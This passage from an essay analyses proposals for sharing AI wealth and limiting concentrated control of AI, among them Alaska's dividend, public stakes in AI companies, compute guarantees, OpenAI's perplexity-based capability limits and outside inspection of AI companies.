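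Concentration matters more for coercion and for attacks on weaker countries. A government can coerce buyers by withholding gallium only because they have few other suppliers, and a small state that depends on two or three data centers can lose much of its computing to an attack in a morning. Moving chip factories and data centers to more countries would reduce these dangers, but it would not reassure a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within a year.

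## Proposals to share AI wealth or restrain those who control it

Many proposals aim to make concentrated AI wealth less dangerous, such as spreading chip factories and data centers across more countries. The table sorts the main proposals by how they might limit conflict.

| Proposal | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Wealth funds and citizen dividends | Size of the prize |
| Revenue formulas and guaranteed compute | Credibility of promises between regions or states |
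| Antitrust, public compute and open-weight models | Size of the prize |
| Technology that keeps people economically necessary | Cost of fighting or repressing them |
| Agreed limits on AI capability | Credibility of promises, by slowing shifts in power |

Sharing income shrinks the prize only if the winner has to keep sharing. In the earlier example, two rivals dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If 60 of the 100 goes to citizens whoever wins, the rivals are disputing only 40, and they can overestimate their chances of winning by a combined 50 percentage points before the bargaining range disappears. If the winner can cancel the payments, the prize remains 100 and the limit is 20 points.

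### The Alaska Permanent Fund

In 1969 Alaska earned $900 million by leasing oil land at Prudhoe Bay and spent the money within a few years. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund, which now holds more than $80 billion. The state may invest the principal but cannot spend it unless voters approve another amendment. Legislators can spend the investment earnings.

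Since 1982 Alaska has used some of the earnings of its Permanent Fund to pay residents a yearly dividend. The first was $1,000, and state law set later ones at about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. Governor Jay Hammond hoped the payments would give every resident a reason to protect the fund from politicians, and for a long time they did. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could use some of the earnings to pay for government, 83% said no.

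Then oil prices fell. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large deficit, vetoed half of the dividend money, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that, regardless of the formula, the legislature has to approve dividends every year and the governor can veto them. A 2018 law limited the state's annual draw from the fund to about 5% of its value but did not say how to divide the money between dividends and public services, and politicians have argued about the split ever since. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, promised full dividends and mostly failed to deliver them. Residents got $3,284 in 2022, including a one-time energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025.

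Alaska's constitution protected the Permanent Fund's principal even when money ran short, but only ordinary law protected the dividend, and that protection did not last. Alaskans settled these disputes through votes and lawsuits, as they probably would have without a dividend. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Guettabi and Reimer, 2020) found that property crime fell by 8% in the weeks after dividend payments, while violent crime did not change.

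### A promise that rulers can break

Alaskans can vote out a governor who cuts the dividend. Iranians had less protection when their government replaced fuel and food subsidies with monthly cash payments in 2010. The government left the amount unchanged for years and let inflation destroy most of its value. In 2019 an increase in fuel prices set off protests, and security forces killed hundreds of people.

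The risk of cancellation reduces what a dividend is worth. If people discount future money by 4% a year, a guaranteed $1,000 a year forever is worth $25,000 today. A 10% chance each year that the government permanently ends the payments lowers that value to about $6,400. People who gave up lasting political or economic power for such a dividend would make a poor bargain.

A dividend doesn't solve Powell's commitment problem, because it is a promise about the future. Hammond's idea can make that promise more credible where citizens can punish whoever breaks it, but it would do little for people whose votes no longer count and whose work and taxes the ruler no longer needs.

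Private ownership is somewhat safer, because a government would have to confiscate people's property to end it. Korinek and Lockwood list universal basic capital, which would give people broad ownership of AI companies, among the measures governments could adopt before AI displaces much human work. But people can lose shares without confiscation. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply or put them in funds that collapsed, while a few businessmen ended up with much of Russian industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but owners would be unable to use their wealth in an emergency.

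Korinek and Lockwood also list windfall clauses, in which companies commit in advance to share exceptional profits. Such a promise is cheap to make early. A company with a 1% chance of earning $1 trillion gives up an expected $2 billion by promising to share a fifth of it. If the company earns the trillion, it owes $200 billion and may be powerful enough to avoid paying.

### Public stakes in AI companies

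Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June 2026. His bill would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales give half their stock to a public fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The bill would authorize spending 5% of the shares' average value each year on dividends and public services. Sanders expects the first dividends to be about $1,000 per person.

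*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay, values the fund at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own half the companies' stock, they would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than two and a half times Nvidia's annual profit at its latest quarterly rate. Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms are not profitable yet.

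Cameron argues that Silicon Valley companies are too different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds for the comparison to work. The risk, at least, is different, because Norway and Alaska invested their oil money in thousands of companies around the world, while this fund would hold shares in a single industry and could never sell them.

President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a reported plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to pay for an investment fund for Americans. By July the company was in early talks about giving up 5%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also floated the idea of other leading AI companies giving the same share. Five percent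 of a company worth $3 trillion would be $150 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $22 a year.

A stake that small would hardly change what citizens have to lose from a conflict, but it could influence the government. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even 2% of such a company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help it grow. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests the companies may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government that owned a lot of AI stock would lose money if it enforced a limit on AI.

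Sanders wants voting rights as well as income, so that the public has "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI. But under his bill, the president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, subject to Senate approval. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that the government would get seats on the companies' own boards, and that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. If the law survived, whoever won the presidency would have a great deal of influence over half the votes in every leading AI company, and a faction that seized the government would get those votes too.

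Shares without votes would avoid this problem but would make the income less secure. A company could keep its profits, or spend them on executives and new data centers, and the public could not stop it. The votes would therefore help protect the public from the companies, but they would be dangerous if a president controlled them. State governments could choose some of the board members, or citizens could elect them, but this would help only if the president could not fire members who disagreed with him.

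### Sharing between regions and countries

Revenue formulas can also give regions a reason to accept AI development. Under the equal split described earlier, a state got back only $2 million of the $100 million in tax that its new data center raised. If the host state kept half and all 50 states split the rest, it would receive $51 million and have a good reason to build, while the other states would receive $1 million each. The central government can rewrite an ordinary formula, as Nigeria's did after the civil war, but a formula set in the constitution is harder to change.

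A guaranteed formula for sharing wealth can't satisfy two sides that together expect to win more by fighting than there is to share. In the example based on Morelli and Rohner's model, a resource-rich region and the center together demanded 128 out of 100, so no formula could satisfy both unless war would destroy enough to lower their combined demands to 100. Placing new data centers in several regions would work better in that case, because it would reduce what any one region could take with it if it seceded.

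Between countries, sharing AI wealth may mean sharing compute. A leading country could guarantee others access if they accepted limits on dangerous uses of AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered a similar bargain, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept a right to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every country joined. But shared technology can also help people build weapons. Canada had supplied India, which never signed the treaty, with a reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test.

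A guarantee of compute is more credible if the chips are in the country that receives them, because the supplier can't cut off access by closing an account. The supplier keeps some leverage because the country needs new chips to maintain its capacity. If chips lose 30% of their earning power each year, a country that stops receiving new ones has about a third of its original capacity, in value, after three years. That may be a reasonable balance, since the recipient has time to find alternatives and the supplier can still respond to a serious violation.

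Countries that expect to win may refuse to share. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention treated deep-seabed minerals as the common heritage of mankind and required mining companies to share revenue and technology. The United States objected, and negotiators weakened the terms in 1994, but the US Senate still did not approve the treaty.

### Spreading control

Antitrust cases could prevent companies from using one monopoly to gain another, although the current cases would not change who makes advanced chips. Breaking up companies would also do little to reduce the concentration of power in one country. If a court split Google's 25% of the world's AI compute between two equal companies, the HHI for ownership would fall by about 310 points. The five American hyperscalers would become six, but together they would still own 71% of the world's AI compute and remain under the same government's authority.

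Governments and universities can build public computing centers so that researchers don't depend on a few companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced AI chips. A single commercial site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had about 200,000 that year. A public center of Isambard's size can support independent research and tests of other people's models, but it can't compete with the leading companies. If a government built a center large enough to compete, people would also have a reason to try to take control of it.

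Open-weight models spread control more widely, but they leave the scarce chips where they are.

Drago and Laine want to preserve people's bargaining power rather than just their income. Their program against the intelligence curse has three parts. Society should first protect itself against AI catastrophes, because fear of them strengthens the case for central control. It should then spread AI that makes people more productive, and later AI that serves individual users and gives everyone some control in the AI economy. Finally, it should make institutions more democratic. If the second part works, a ruler who represses people will lose valuable work, which gives the ruler a reason not to repress them that doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

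The difficulty comes from their own account of automation. They imagine an AI system that costs $10,000 a year and replaces a junior employee who costs at least $50,000. If the company kept the employee to work with the system, it would pay at least $60,000. It would do so only if the two together produced at least $50,000 more than the system alone, and a company that kept people for any other reason could lose to its competitors. Subsidies could help at first, and Korinek and Lockwood also want governments to steer technology toward helping workers. Neither proposal can keep people necessary if AI eventually does nearly everything better and more cheaply.

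### The danger of spreading powerful AI

The strongest objection to dispersal is that some capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them. If five organizations control an AI system that could help create a pandemic, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing one, the total risk is about 0.5% a year. If a thousand organizations have the system, the risk is about 63% a year. A company that hosts a model can also cut off a dangerous customer, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from using them.

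Supporters of dispersal can reply that the 0.1% may depend on how many organizations have the capability. An organization that shares it with a thousand others gains little power from it, while one of only five might be tempted to use it against a government or a rival. They can also argue that dispersal would give the system to many defenders. This second argument is fairly strong for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to test and distribute than a pathogen takes to spread.

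Drago and Laine put improving society's defenses first, which would make it safer to spread later models. The three-month lag between the best closed and open models gives defenders some warning, though probably not enough to prepare for a new disease.

Several independent bodies could also share authority over what a dangerous model may do, without distributing the model itself beyond a few secure data centers. This would not help a small company compete, but it would make the model less useful to someone planning a coup.

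### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. They also argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition helps keep power from becoming concentrated. Shared limits are meant to keep cautious companies from being put at a disadvantage by that competition. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

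OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) before seeing it. If it gave the *N* actual tokens the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*).

A model that gives every token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

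Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but sees two problems, one of which is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models that each give a passage a probability of 2<sup>−300</sup> predict it equally well, but if one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are 8 and about 13.5. Measuring loss per character would fix this, although companies would still have to agree on the test passages and keep them out of the training data.

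The more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an agent. Mowshowitz finds little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

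Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a similar objection on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, and that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit is supposed to prevent, but they are harder to define, since companies could disagree about what counts as research done by AI.

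### Who could check

Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not name an initial limit, an inspector or a penalty. It leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI similarly called for people around the world to set AI's bounds democratically, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

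Outside inspectors can already see a good deal inside some companies. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A rival company, or the Chinese government, would have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence. That might be enough to sustain an agreement between companies if they all trusted the same inspector, but probably not one between governments.

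In September, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the audits. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord could give inspectors access to the companies, but it has no legal force, and the companies that signed it are all American.

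Governments could monitor some AI development from outside data centers by tracking large chip purchases. This worked best when training was mostly pretraining. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but later stages now matter much more. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that companies also improve results by letting models reason for longer during use. An outside inspector might know how many chips a data center had without knowing whether they were serving customers or building a more dangerous model.

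### Whether limits would protect the leaders

Limits on AI capability could either reduce the leading company's advantage or preserve it, depending on their form. If the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 60, a shared ceiling of 110 would let the follower eventually catch up. If each company could instead improve by up to 10% a year, the leader could reach 110 and the follower 66 after one year, widening the gap from 40 to 44.

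OpenAI proposes a series of ceilings, but the first company to prove that its safeguards work could move past one while the others waited. The proof could be expensive. A $500 million test would be a minor expense for Google but would keep out most newcomers. Public inspectors who tested every company's model for free would remove some of wealthy companies' advantage.

An effective limit could avert a preventive war between states. In the earlier ten-year example, cutting the first year's loss of strength from 0.10 to 0.05 was enough to make the declining state wait instead of attacking. But a limit on American companies alone would help China catch up, which might reassure Beijing and alarm Washington. If both countries agreed to stop and one secretly continued, that country could gain a larger and more sudden advantage than in an open race, so an unverified limit could make both sides more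 nervous.

### If concentration is unavoidable

Some proposals would fail if a few chokepoints and AI systems remained dominant whatever governments did. Antitrust and public compute could still help slightly. Open-weight models would do little if running them required the same scarce chips, and a program to keep people economically necessary would fail if their work were no longer needed.

Taxes on economic rent would still work and might become easier to collect. Korinek and Lockwood point out that taxing rent, unlike taxing the normal return on an investment, does not discourage investment. A constitution could require the government to save part of the revenue, as Alaska's does, and could also fix the shares for citizens and regions. Limits on capability could work too, since inspections are easier when there are only a few companies.

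All of these proposals depend on someone who can make the government or the companies comply. The most useful protection may therefore be to divide authority over assets that cannot themselves be divided. If using a powerful AI system for police or military work required approval from three bodies, and each had an independent 10% chance of going along with an illegal plan, the chance that all three would approve it would be 0.1%. If one person could appoint and dismiss the members of all three, that chance would be close to 10%.

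Before anyone knows who will control the most valuable AI, most companies and politicians have some reason to accept rules that would protect them if someone else gained control. Whoever does gain control will have much less reason to accept those rules.
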